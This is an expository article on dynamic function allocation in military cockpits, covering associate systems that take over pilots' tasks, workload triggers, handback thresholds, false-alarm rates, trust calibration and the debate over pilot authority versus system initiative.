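# Dynamic function allocation in the cockpit: associate systems that take over tasks, and pilots' trust in them

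## What dynamic function allocation is and what an associate system does

Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and machines. Designers usually settle it once, before a machine enters service. In dynamic function allocation, the division can change during the work, so a task may pass from the pilot to software and later back again. An associate system is cockpit software that shares much of a crew member's job in this way. It generally follows the pilot's lead, but it also takes over tasks unprompted when its model of the situation indicates that it should. The two largest programmes to develop such systems, one for US Air Force fighters and one for US Army helicopters, ran between the mid-1980s and 1999.

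*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) illustrates dynamic function allocation with two minutes of a helicopter mission. A pilot and copilot are flying towards an area they have to reconnoitre when an enemy threat appears that was not in the mission plan. They have to manoeuvre to reduce the chance of detection, scan with the sensors to identify the threat, and send a "spot report", a short radio message that tells friendly forces what they have met. The copilot could write the report, but the software composes and sends it without being asked while the copilot works the sensors.

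The crew had given permission earlier, though. In Miller's example, the pilots have approved three ways of sending the report: the copilot does it alone, the software does it subject to the copilot's final approval, or the software does it alone. They can mark one of these as strongly preferred. During the flight, the software chooses among them by weighing that preference against the work each option would save. This example is a designer's illustration. When eight pilots flew the system in a simulator in 1998, it did not include task allocation because its builders had lacked the time and money to add it.

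### Static allocation and Fitts's list

Under static allocation each task has one owner for the whole flight. The best-known guide to choosing the owner dates from 1951. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, led ten psychologists in planning research for American air traffic control, and one chapter of their report asked how to divide responsibility between people and machines. Their answer included eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. In paraphrase:

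| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
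| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means that machines should do whatever they do better than people, and people should do the rest. But the psychologists who made it wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and they doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machinery and step in when it broke down. In 1962 Fitts called the effort of making a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough but accurate description of what engineers automate, since the main reason to automate a task is that a machine performs it better. Their defence supports the list as a summary of design decisions, but leaves open whether one division of tasks can suit every minute of a flight.

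In a spot report, filling in a position from the navigation system is routine work, which belongs in the right-hand column, but deciding whether an ambiguous sensor return deserves a report takes judgment, which belongs in the left. The list therefore splits the task without settling who should do it, and it doesn't account for how busy the copilot is. In a 1994 recollection quoted by de Winter and Dodou, the engineer William Rouse said the dynamic alternative grew out of frustration with this approach. He observed that either the human or the computer could do a task acceptably in many situations, and questioned why it should be tied to one of them.

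### Why one division does not fit a whole flight

The usual argument against a fixed division of tasks is that workload, or how much the current tasks demand of the person doing them, varies widely in a cockpit. On a quiet leg the copilot has plenty of time to write a report. Two minutes later, the copilot may have to write the same report while scanning with sensors and choosing a weapon. Miller measured workload with the TLX, a questionnaire on which pilots rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

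Both too much work and too little do harm. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, say automation became a practical necessity because flying can demand more than a person can give. But they also cite research in which having too little to do led to boredom, stress and worse performance. A fixed division of tasks between crew and automation leaves the crew idle for much of the flight if it is designed for the busiest minute, or overloaded when a threat appears if it is designed for the quiet periods. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, thought boredom was a smaller problem in military flying than in automated airliners, except in long-haul military transports.

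Idleness also threatens the pilot's situation awareness. Vogl and colleagues use the psychologist Mica Endsley's model of it, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. For the helicopter crew, that means seeing the threat symbol on the map, understanding that the weapon can reach their present route, and working out where the next ridge will hide them. A crew that has had no part in a task for an hour may lack this awareness when the task returns to them. The 1951 report had already made this point about air traffic controllers, who could not make sensible decisions in an emergency unless they had an adequate picture of the traffic just before it.

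Army engineers were still making similar complaints decades later. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (2019), written for the Army's next generation of helicopters, argues that traditional function allocation exploits the strengths of automation but not those of people, copes badly with abnormal events, and underestimates the work of managing the automation. Advocates of dynamic allocation should take the last complaint seriously too, because moving tasks around is also work. Parasuraman and colleagues reported the hope that flexible systems would even out workload and maintain pilots' skills, but acknowledged that in 1992 hardly any experiments supported it.

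### Three forms, by who can move a task

Dynamic allocation comes in different forms, and the practical difference between them is who has the power to move a task.

In adaptable automation, only the human can change the allocation. A copilot who sees that the next minute will be busy can press a button to hand the spot report to the software. If the copilot forgets, or is too busy to press the button, the report remains the copilot's task. Vogl and colleagues identify this as the weakness of adaptable automation, since choosing the right setting is one more job for a pilot who may already have too many. The difference from static allocation is small. Vogl and colleagues class an ordinary autopilot as static, although the pilot can switch it on and off, because its share of the work stays constant once it is running.

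In a second arrangement, only the system can reallocate the task. The software moves the spot report to the machine when it detects the threat or estimates that the copilot's workload is high. This event or estimate is called the trigger. When the workload estimate falls, the software returns reporting to the copilot, which is called a handback. The copilot can neither offer the task nor refuse to give it up. Reallocation therefore takes no effort from the crew when they have the least to spare, but the copilot cannot stop a wrong estimate from moving the task.

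When both the copilot and the software can move tasks, the arrangement is full dynamic function allocation. During the quiet leg, the copilot can hand the report to the software just to be rid of it. If the threat appears before the copilot has done so, the software can take the report itself. Because either can change the division of tasks, each has to keep track of what the other has done, more than in either of the simpler forms.

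Researchers often use "adaptive automation" for any system that makes or starts changes to its own share of the work, whether or not the pilot can also move tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues list "adaptive aiding" and "adaptive function allocation" as other names for it. Readers can therefore infer little from a system's label about what its pilot can do.

It also leaves open whether the system has to ask before taking over a task. The software may offer to take the spot report and wait for a yes, which is an accepted takeover, or take it without asking, which is an imposed one. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the designers of the Air Force's Pilot's Associate envisaged it acting without the pilot's consent only where failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. A late radio message would not obviously meet that test. The Army's example avoids this problem by getting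 consent on the ground, but that consent covers a type of situation, not the particular one the crew is in. Designers and their critics have argued ever since over who should have the power to reassign tasks.

### What makes a system an associate

An autopilot holding a course has one function. If a threat appears ahead, it keeps holding the course because it has no representation of why the pilot chose it. Miller describes the helicopter's advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment similarly, as highly capable but each with a single function and no explicit reference to the operator's goals. The associate was an additional layer of software that connected this equipment through a continuously updated model of the crew's tasks.

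Miller defines associate systems as collections of intelligent aids that together behave like a capable human. They cover roughly the same breadth of activity as a human expert, take the initiative when necessary but generally follow a human colleague's lead, and coordinate their actions across everything going on at once. This breadth separates an associate from a very good autopilot. It also means that an associate does more than take over tasks. Of the six behaviours Miller lists as visible to pilots, four concern the displays. For example, when a threat appears, the map replaces its navigation symbols with threat symbols and zooms in on the area of contact. When the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page.

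Developers deliberately chose the name "associate" to contrast with "drone", "assistant" and "coach", according to *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006), a history whose first author had worked on such systems for 17 years. The developers wanted a machine with some authority to start its own actions and even interrupt the operator, but one that served the operator's goals and had the operator's authorisation whenever feasible.

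These definitions do not specify how much initiative is "necessary". *Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems* (Paterson and Fehling, 2013), which dates from the early 1990s, gives a more exact account. Its associate decides both whether to consult the human and what action to take. It chooses the combination with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result by the human's own preferences, after accounting for the drawbacks of asking. The paper's example is a robotic Mars rover that meets a field of rocks and has to decide how wide a detour to make. People on Earth may read the camera image better than the rover can, but a message there and back takes between 10 and 45 minutes, and people also need time to study the picture, so the rover should ask only in some cases. In a cockpit the delay is only seconds, but the pilot may be occupied with something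 urgent, such as avoiding a missile.

### A short history

Miller and Dorneich trace the idea of a semi-autonomous aid for the pilot of an advanced aircraft to work by Reising in 1978. The Pilot's Associate followed in the 1980s as a demonstration for the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its start is usually dated to February 1986, though Miller and Dorneich also date its two parallel contracts to 1985. Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas each held one, worth about $40 million. *Pilot's Associate*, a conference paper from October 1985, already used the name and set out the analysis needed to select which crew decisions and actions such a system should be given. The programme was aimed at single-seat fighters, whose pilots have no copilot to share the work, and by 1991 each team had demonstrated a full mission in simulation.

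Merkel (1987), in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, considered how the technology might be applied to helicopters, and the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate later applied it to a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter. Miller and Dorneich date the contract to 1995 and put its cost at nearly $80 million, which made the programme the Army's largest single research and development effort for much of its life. It ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. The programme's director, Bruce Tenney, said the Army was good at generating information for the pilot, but there was a basic limit to how much of it he could absorb quickly.

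By 2006, the two historians had counted more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries, with a total cost conservatively estimated at $240 million. Britain, France, Germany and Canada all had their own. The historians also note ruefully that the most widely deployed related system was Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Office.

### Surprise and trust

Associate systems make automation surprises, an old cockpit problem, harder to avoid. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something the crew did not expect, with or without a fault. For example, the copilot might begin to transmit the spot report and find that the software sent it 20 seconds ago. Worse, he might stay silent because he thinks the software has sent the report, when it has left the job to him. Neither mistake is likely under a fixed division of tasks, because the copilot always knows whose job the report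 is. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate partly addressed this problem with a row of four small buttons that showed the software's estimate of which tasks the crew and the system were working on, and let a pilot correct it.

Trust determines whether a crew will let such a system act. Miller and Dorneich describe "conservative, mistrusting" pilots who were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it. The standard definition, from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), treats trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, as when the copilot has seen it send twenty accurate reports. Process is how it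 works, as when the copilot knows which sensors supply the position and when they tend to err. Purpose is what the system is for, and the copilot may rely on the designers' intention to relieve a busy crew even before seeing much of the system's record.

Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs in the current situation. A copilot who trusts the system too much may send out a report that places the enemy in the wrong valley. Too little trust leads the copilot to check every line of an accurate report, so having the system take over the task saves no work. The right level of trust can also differ between tasks in the same minute, since software that reports positions without error may still be poor at judging whether the crew intends to attack or slip past the enemy.

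## How an associate decides to take over a task

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had a procedure for assigning tasks across the whole cockpit at once. Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the software drew up a new arrangement of people, automation, displays and controls. According to Miller, only some of these recalculations changed anything the crew could see. The 1998 simulation did not include task allocation, so the account below describes only the design.

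### Working out what the crew is doing

The software kept two running records, a context model and a task network. The context model described the aircraft and its surroundings, including any threats the sensors had found. The task network listed every task a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of doing each, and tracked which tasks were under way, expected or finished. Before takeoff, it also took in the mission plan.

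Each task in the network had conditions that started and ended it. In the spot-report example, a task called "actions on contact" starts when the sensors detect the unplanned threat. The report is part of that task, so it has to be made, and this is settled before the software considers how busy the copilot is.

Sensors miss some threats, and Miller gives small-arms fire as an example. If a crew came under rifle fire, the danger would not appear in the context model, and the software would go on helping them with a quiet transit flight. Another component, the crew intent estimator, therefore compared the pilots' actions with stored templates of known plans. If the pilot swerved, turned the weapons towards something and started talking on the radio, the estimator could infer that the crew was responding to contact and start that task itself. When the crew later decided to fight, the estimator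 could add an attack task, with subtasks from choosing a firing position to assessing the damage.

Intent estimation in both American programmes relied mostly on logic. Miller and Dorneich describe it as deduction from the mission plan and from what the aircraft's systems can do. It suits military helicopter flying because crews train exhaustively in set procedures, so a few actions can reveal which procedure they are following. But the same actions can fit more than one plan. A pilot who turns hard to avoid a cable may briefly look like a pilot under fire. A crew may also decide to ignore a threat, and pilots in the 1998 simulation said the software occasionally prepared them to deal with one they meant to fly past.

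Many assistants that rely on a plan also can no longer help once unexpected events have made it obsolete, according to *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, a proposal for helicopters that work with unmanned aircraft. The paper proposes software that works out which plans would explain the pilot's behaviour, using a mathematical model that allows for uncertainty about the mission and its surroundings.

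### Choosing who does the task

Once the network showed that a spot report was coming, the software looked up the approved ways of dividing the work between the two pilots and the automation. It did this for tasks that had not yet started, so the design would give the report to the automation before the copilot began writing it rather than partway through, though he might still have been expecting to write it.

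Each option came with a list of what the people involved would need to know, in order of importance. For instance, a copilot who has to approve a report needs to see the draft, which takes up screen space. The software tried to fit these needs onto the available displays and sound channels, and tallied the flaws in the resulting arrangement, such as missing information, a display that changed too much, or a departure from what the pilots expected. It then estimated how much work the arrangement would give each person, and a scoring function combined that estimate with the tally.

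The score included a penalty for going against pilots' expectations. Funk and Miller (2001) explain in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* that the software could still place information somewhere the pilot did not expect if the gain was large enough. Preferences about who did a task worked in a similar way. If a crew strongly preferred to write its own reports, the automation was less likely to be given that task, but only the list of approved options could rule it out.

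If time remained, the software revisited its choices and looked for an arrangement with a better score. When time ran out, it sent the cockpit the best one it had found, which may not have been the best possible. Miller accepts this compromise because reaction time is critical near an enemy, and says that speed may sometimes have to take priority even over the operator's autonomy.

### Scoring the spot report

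A small calculation shows how a preference can hold on a quiet leg and give way when a threat appears. The numbers below are invented, and so is the formula, which is much simpler than a score for a whole cockpit. Let *e* be the effort an option demands of the copilot and *p* the penalty for departing from the crew's preference. Let *w* be the cost of each extra unit of effort, which rises as the copilot gets busier. Then:

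cost = *w* × *e* + *p*

The software picks the option with the lowest cost. Suppose that this crew prefers the copilot to write the report himself.

| Option | Effort *e* | Penalty *p* | Quiet leg (*w* = 0.5) | Moderately busy (*w* = 1) | Threat ahead (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 6 | 0 | **3** | 6 | 18 |
| Automation, with copilot's approval | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 9 |
| Automation alone | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

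On the quiet leg, the copilot keeps the report. The choice changes to automation with approval when *w* passes 0.75, because 6*w* then exceeds 2*w* + 3. At *w* = 2 it changes to automation without approval, because the effort of even a glance at the draft then outweighs the crew's dislike of an unsupervised message.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of effort. Suppose the copilot does not trust the automation and checks every message after it is sent, which takes one unit of effort. Automation alone then scores 10 at *w* = 3, and approval, at 9, becomes the better choice. If the score leaves out this checking, the software sends the message anyway, and the copilot checks it on top of his other work. The deadline matters too. If the software has compared only the first two options when time runs out, it will ask for approval at *w* = 3, although automation alone scored better in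 the original table.

The copilot does not see this calculation. The value of *w* depends on his other tasks, so if he writes one report himself and is then given a sensor scan, he may find ten minutes later that the software has sent the next report. Funk and Miller call this unpredictability, even when the system's choice is technically right. They describe a trade-off between how well a system adapts, how much work it leaves to people and how unpredictable it is. They think a system in a complex setting probably cannot both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable. Their argument is conceptual and draws on experience from two associate programmes.

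### Safeguards in the helicopter design

The strongest protection came before takeoff, when a designer recorded the crew's preferences and the constraints on each task. In the invented example, a crew that refused to let automation act alone would remove the bottom row of the table. The software could then only prepare a report and wait for the copilot's approval, however busy he became. Miller and Dorneich say that associate programmes usually obtained this sort of authorisation on the ground, either for specific behaviours or for a general level of autonomy.

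The four-button display dealt with a different danger, that the software would misread what the crew was doing. Its text gave the overall mission context and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the software. Every later choice depended on the set of active tasks, so a pilot who corrected a mistaken attack task would not have to reject the weapons page, the map symbols and the target list one at a time. Miller and Dorneich compare this to telling a human copilot that there will be no attack for now, so he should stop trying to help with one.

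Funk and Miller would want a display like this even if the software inferred intent perfectly. They think the Air Force's earlier Pilot's Associate was somewhat too autonomous, and they compare such systems to a "strong but silent" crew member, a type that research on human crews had shown to cause trouble. They give the example of a driver who decides on the way home to stop for milk. If the navigation system then gives an instruction to turn right without showing that it has registered the change of plan, the driver cannot tell whether the turn leads to the shop or to the house.

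But the display showed only the highest-priority task for each crew member and for the software, so a minor task such as a spot report could be reassigned without appearing on it.

Pilots could also use a page called TAILOR, before or during the flight, to turn off any or all of the software's behaviours if they proved a nuisance. But switching one off also removes its help, takes a moment's attention and cannot recall a message already sent.

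### The Munich associate

Engineers at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, designed a more reserved associate. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built it into a simulator of a transport helicopter whose commander also directs several unmanned reconnaissance aircraft. The other pilot flies the helicopter and manages its systems. The associate's basic rule is to let the crew do their job for as long as possible. Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte had published three rules for when it should step in, in 2010:

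1. If the crew's attention is not on the most important task, direct it there.
2. If the crew is overtaxed even so, turn the situation into one they can handle.
3. If they are in principle unable to do the task and failure would cost too much, take the task over as a last resort.

To follow these rules, the software has to determine which tasks the crew should be doing, which they are doing, and how much more they can take on. It gets the tasks they should be doing from a task model and a mission plan, and infers what they are doing from what they look at, press and say. To estimate how much more they can take on, it uses eight numbers that the task model holds for each task, one for each kind of mental resource. Seeing where something is and reading text use different resources, for example, as do operating a control by hand and speaking. The software combines the numbers for all simultaneous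 tasks and adds a penalty where two of them compete for the same resource. It can therefore detect that a pilot is overloaded and identify the cause, such as two tasks that both need his eyes.

The software also predicts workload peaks by breaking each part of the planned mission into elementary tasks, placing them on a timeline and estimating the demand at each point. A predicted peak is one of its three triggers. The others are a neglected task, which the plan called for but nobody has done in time, and a critical event, such as a system failure or a threat to an unmanned aircraft.

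After a trigger, the software first checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. If not, it simulates their workload with the missing task added. If they could cope, it displays a message and highlights the relevant objects. Otherwise, it simplifies the situation, perhaps by offering a button that carries out a proposed solution at one press, or by raising the level of automation of another system. It may take over the task only if the crew cannot handle the problem and the risk is high or extreme.

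With the button, the pilot accepts the takeover, because nothing happens until the pilot presses it. In the final step, the associate imposes the takeover. Raising the level of automation falls between the two, since it can shift part of a task to the machine without asking the pilot.

Brand and Schulte describe a case in which the software took over an entire task. A heavily loaded helicopter was taking off from a landing zone with enemy troops approaching from the south. The pilot needed more than the engines' maximum continuous power, and the planned route turned sharply to the north soon after takeoff. He still had to complete two of the three parts of a checklist that, among other things, switched on the helicopter's electronic defences. The software detected that he was flying the takeoff while working out his position on the map, and classed this as a workload peak because both tasks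 made heavy demands on his spatial vision. The task model contained three versions of the checklist with different amounts of automation, and the software selected the fully automatic one.

That decision interprets the third rule broadly. A military pilot can normally complete a three-part checklist, but an estimate of this pilot's workload indicated that he could not do it just then, and the software treated this as if he were unable to do it at all. This reading is sensible for a crew under threat, but it allows the last resort in many more situations than the rule appears to, and it makes the takeover depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

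Even so, the Munich associate would probably treat a spot report quite differently from the American one. It might give an overworked copilot a reminder or a one-press button. A late message would seldom pose the high risk required for the last step, taking over the task, so the copilot would usually keep the final say. The American software could send the report just because doing so scored best, provided that the crew had approved that option. When the Munich software does take over a task, a synthetic voice announces it and a display adds it to a list of adopted tasks. Brand and Schulte still say transparency should be improved, and suggest that the system could announce changes in the division of tasks beforehand.

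### What can trigger a takeover

The simplest trigger is an event that planners specify in advance. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a fighter that automates all its defensive measures when it begins a sudden climb to release a weapon. They also describe the US Navy's Aegis system for defending ships, which let the commander choose a few rules to suit the surroundings. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft came within a set range, and an operator pressed the button to fire. In another, meant for attacks too fast for people to react to, the system acted alone. The set of rules was kept small so that the commander could foresee what they would do.

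An event trigger is weak because it operates regardless of the copilot's state. When a threat appears, the associate takes over on the assumption that the copilot will be overloaded, but he may have a free minute and a clear view.

Performance gives more direct evidence. A system can measure how well pilots do their main task, such as how closely they hold a course, or give them a small extra task, such as responding to a signal, and check whether their reactions slow down. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues regarded extra tasks as the basis of the most reliable workload measures, though they found few sensitive measures that would be easy to use in a cockpit. An extra task also adds to the workload it measures. Performance on the main task may decline late, since a good pilot can keep flying accurately by working very hard and dropping less important tasks. The Munich trigger for neglected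 tasks checks for these dropped tasks.

Physiological signals could reveal strain earlier. Researchers have used heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, which can be measured continuously, even when a pilot is watching a screen and thinking hard but pressing nothing. But these signals are difficult to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast in almost any setting, whereas a brain response of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without details of the task and the recording. They also expected electrical interference, cost and pilots' mistrust to be obstacles.

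The big American associate programmes discussed physiological measurement but mostly did without it, partly because the equipment was not ready, according to Miller and Dorneich. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit was an early exception. The US Army remains interested. *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, by Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues, addresses the subject for the Army's next generation of helicopters. The Army has also built a test system in which estimated workload triggers the automation.

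A model can calculate workload from the tasks, without sensors attached to the pilot. It can also predict future workload, as the Munich software does. However, if the model is built for an average pilot, the associate will take work away from an excellent one who has capacity to spare. Pilots also manage their own workload by planning ahead, postponing jobs or doing half of one now, and a model that leaves this out will predict peaks that don't occur. Parasuraman and colleagues add the military objection that an enemy will deliberately do things no model predicts.

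Models and measurements can also mislead the software if they reduce workload to a single number. A copilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still be able to listen to a radio message easily. If the software has only an overall reading of "high", it could take over the radio when he needs help with the map. The Munich model's use of separate resources is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

Both helicopter associates combined several methods of deciding when to take over a task. The American design combined events detected by sensors with models of intent and workload. The Munich design used events, neglected tasks and a workload model fed by observations of the crew. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that such hybrids might combine the strengths of the individual methods.

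### Thresholds for taking and returning a task

Before an associate can use a workload estimate to decide when to take over a task, someone must set the level that counts as too high. Parasuraman and colleagues list two options, a fixed "red line" and a threshold that changes with the pilot's recent workload. Either way, the system also needs a rule for handing the task back.

If the software uses the same workload threshold to take a task and to give it back, the task can bounce between the copilot and the software, even if the workload estimate is perfect. Suppose workload is scored from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70. The copilot's other tasks come to 60 and the spot report adds 15, so his total is 75 and the software takes the report. His workload drops to 60, which is below the threshold, so the software gives the report back. That puts him at 75 again, and the software takes the report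 again.

Using separate thresholds for taking over a task and returning it keeps the task from switching back and forth. Suppose the software takes over the report when the copilot's workload rises above 70 and returns it only when his workload falls below 45. After the takeover his workload is 60, so the software keeps the report. When his other tasks fall below 45, he gets the report back. It adds 15, so his total is still under 60, well short of another takeover. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the workload of the task that moves, plus a margin for errors in the estimate. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

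Parasuraman and colleagues drew on a psychological theory to argue for limiting rapid switching. In this theory, skilled actions run as learned routines, which take time to assemble, so a pilot who keeps losing and regaining a task may never get the routine going properly. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis that was still being tested. The theory is also a reason to avoid very long gaps, because a pilot who gets a task back after one may need time to retrieve the routine and may perform badly until then.

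The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate used a score that penalized display instability. It had no simple pair of thresholds, but the penalty has much the same effect, because a new arrangement has to be better than the current one by more than the penalty for changing.

### Why most takeovers could be false alarms

A trigger can miss a moment when the pilot needs help, or fire when the pilot does not need it. In a cockpit, these false alarms can easily outnumber correct takeovers, even if the trigger seems very accurate.

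Suppose that a pilot needs help in 1% of minutes. The trigger fires in 95% of the minutes when help is needed, and in 5% of those when it is not. Over 10,000 minutes of flying:

- The pilot needs help in 100 minutes, and the trigger fires in 95 of them.
- The pilot needs no help in 9,900 minutes, and the trigger fires in 495 of them.

That makes 590 takeovers, of which 95, or about 16%, are warranted. The pilot would get roughly three unwarranted takeovers per hour of flight, and a warranted one about every hour and three quarters. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation treats each minute as a separate case, though a real misreading might last several minutes.

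Catching every minute of need would raise the share of takeovers that are warranted only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. In a simulated mission full of emergencies, where pilots needed help in 20% of minutes, about 83% of the original trigger's takeovers would be warranted. A successful trial in demanding scenarios therefore does not show how the system would behave on an ordinary flight.

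Mixed triggers can reduce the false alarms. If the software acts only when two triggers agree, each as accurate as the one above and with unrelated errors, it would make about 115 takeovers in 10,000 minutes, and about 78% of them would be warranted. It would also miss 10 of the 100 minutes when the pilot needs help, instead of 5. In a cockpit, though, the errors are often related. A hard turn around a hill can raise a pilot's heart rate and also resemble evasion of gunfire, so both triggers may be wrong at the same time.

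If the software misclassifies the turn as a response to contact and detects that the copilot is busy, it sends a spot report of a threat that does not exist. Prior approval does not prevent this, because the crew approved automatic reports for real contacts and the software treats this as one. Under the Munich rules, the same error would more often produce an on-screen message, which the copilot could quickly dismiss.

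## The arguments over who should be able to move a task

A false alarm does less harm if the copilot can refuse the takeover. But refusing takes attention, and the software is most likely to step in when he has little to spare. Much of the argument over who should decide concerns the middle of a well-known scale of automation, on which the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003), a review for NASA, reproduces the scale. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, so a spot report would wait for the copilot's approval. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action, so the report might go out after ten seconds unless the copilot stopped it. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human, so the copilot would hear about the report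 only after it had gone.

A veto treats silence as consent, so a copilot who is too busy to read the warning loses the decision. This makes a veto less of a compromise between an accepted takeover and an imposed one than it seems. According to Prinzel, researchers have used "adaptive automation" for anything from level 3, where the computer only narrows down the options, to level 9, where it acts and then decides whether to tell the human. People who argue for or against adaptive automation may therefore have very different systems in mind.

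### The case for system initiative

In 1988, William Rouse made the best-known case for letting the system move tasks. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, Rouse wrote that an aid should give more help as the demands on a person approach the point where performance would suffer unacceptably. He added that the aid should become simpler to work with as those demands rise. He thought the aid would probably have to start these changes itself, because the person who needs help already has too much to do.

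The spot report shows the weakness of adaptable automation again. The copilot can easily hand it over on a quiet leg, when he hardly needs to, but he may be too busy to press the button when a threat appears. Rouse's argument requires only that the software have capacity when the copilot has none, even if it is no better than he is at writing reports.

The case for letting the system move tasks is stronger if pilots can be overloaded without noticing. Rouse's passage does not depend on this, but Onken and Schulte's first rule for the Munich associate, to direct the crew's attention to the most important task, is useful only if crews sometimes lose track of that task without realizing it.

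Parasuraman and colleagues thought fighter pilots would be overwhelmed at certain critical times without automation. In their preliminary recommendations, they favour an adaptive system over leaving adaptation to the pilot or the designer alone.

But the report also recommends that the pilot remain "in charge" and constantly aware of what the automation is doing. Designers should make every effort to require the pilot's consent, with rare exceptions for immediate threats to life. The report also calls for explicit rules for pilot and automation, so that the pilot can anticipate when a task will move. It therefore leans towards having the system propose taking a task rather than take it without asking, although it acknowledges that asking for consent affects the pilot's workload.

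Rouse's argument is compatible with this position. If an overloaded pilot cannot start the change, the system must, but it could still wait for a one-word answer or follow instructions the pilot gave earlier. To justify an imposed takeover, its advocates must also argue that even answering would take too long or demand too much of the pilot.

### The case for the pilot's authority

Charles Billings of NASA and David Woods, a researcher on how people work with automation, raised the main objection in 1994. Prinzel quotes them as calling adaptive automation "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. They were also worried because they thought automation in general had reduced people's involvement in the work and weakened their situation awareness.

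Part of the objection is that an associate is harder to predict than an ordinary autopilot. A pilot has to learn how an autopilot responds to the aircraft and the controls, but with an associate he also has to predict how it will respond to him. As the scoring of the spot report showed, the associate's choice can change with an estimate of his workload that he never sees.

Monitoring the automation is also work. In a 1988 argument quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, McDaniel says that a fighter pilot who continuously watches an automated critical function can intervene about one second after it fails. A pilot who is doing something else needs several seconds to work out what has failed and catch up with the situation, and in many cases the aircraft would not survive the delay. He therefore dares not look away, even though the automation has freed his hands. This argument is strongest for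 tasks such as flying close to the ground. A spot report can wait several seconds for a correction, so having the system take it over could bring real relief, provided that the copilot knows who has the job.

Prinzel lists the requirements Billings set out for automation in 1997. The operator should have authority as well as responsibility, receive information at all times and be able to monitor the automation, which should be predictable. The automation should also monitor the operator, and each should communicate its intentions to the other. An associate needs these same abilities to decide whether to take over a task. Under Billings's requirements, it could use them to warn, explain and offer help while the pilot kept control.

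Sheridan suggested that "human-centred automation" was an oxymoron. Prinzel lists 19 things the phrase can mean, some of which conflict. One is to keep the human as the final authority, and another is to engineer the automation to reduce human error. A system that stops a pilot from making a mistake reduces error but overrides the pilot's authority.

### Responsibility without authority

Eric Johnson distinguishes authority from responsibility in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on a project that ran from 2006 to 2010. He defines authority as belonging to whoever has the resources to perform a function, and responsibility as belonging to whoever will have to answer for the outcome, organisationally or legally. People remain responsible for what the automation does unless its designers can prove it safe in all foreseeable conditions.

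Suppose the associate takes over a spot report and puts the enemy in the wrong valley. The copilot may have to answer for the error, even though he did not choose to give up the task and may not have seen the message. He can protect himself only by checking the software's work, which uses some of the attention the takeover was supposed to save. If he has no time to check, or cannot see what the software based its message on, he is in what Woods called the "responsibility-authority double-bind".

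Eric Johnson sees a similar mismatch in the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots selected the wrong one of two waypoints that shared a one-letter label, and the flight management system, the computer that follows the planned route, flew the aircraft into mountainous terrain. The computer managed the flight path, but the pilots remained responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. The pilots had handed over the task themselves, so the case shows that a mismatch can arise even when the computer doesn't impose a takeover.

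The NASA project also simulated airliners arriving and approaching to land under four divisions of work, from mostly manual to highly automated. It counted the monitoring caused by mismatches separately from other monitoring. Designers could do the same for an associate system and compare that monitoring with the work its takeovers save, although the project left modelling dynamic allocation to later research.

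The case for pilot authority also has a weakness under these definitions. A pilot who has the formal right to do a task but no time to do it lacks authority in Eric Johnson's sense. Leaving the spot report with an overloaded copilot therefore creates a mismatch too, since he is responsible for a message he cannot write. An override button helps only if he has time to notice the problem and press the button.

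### Delegation in advance

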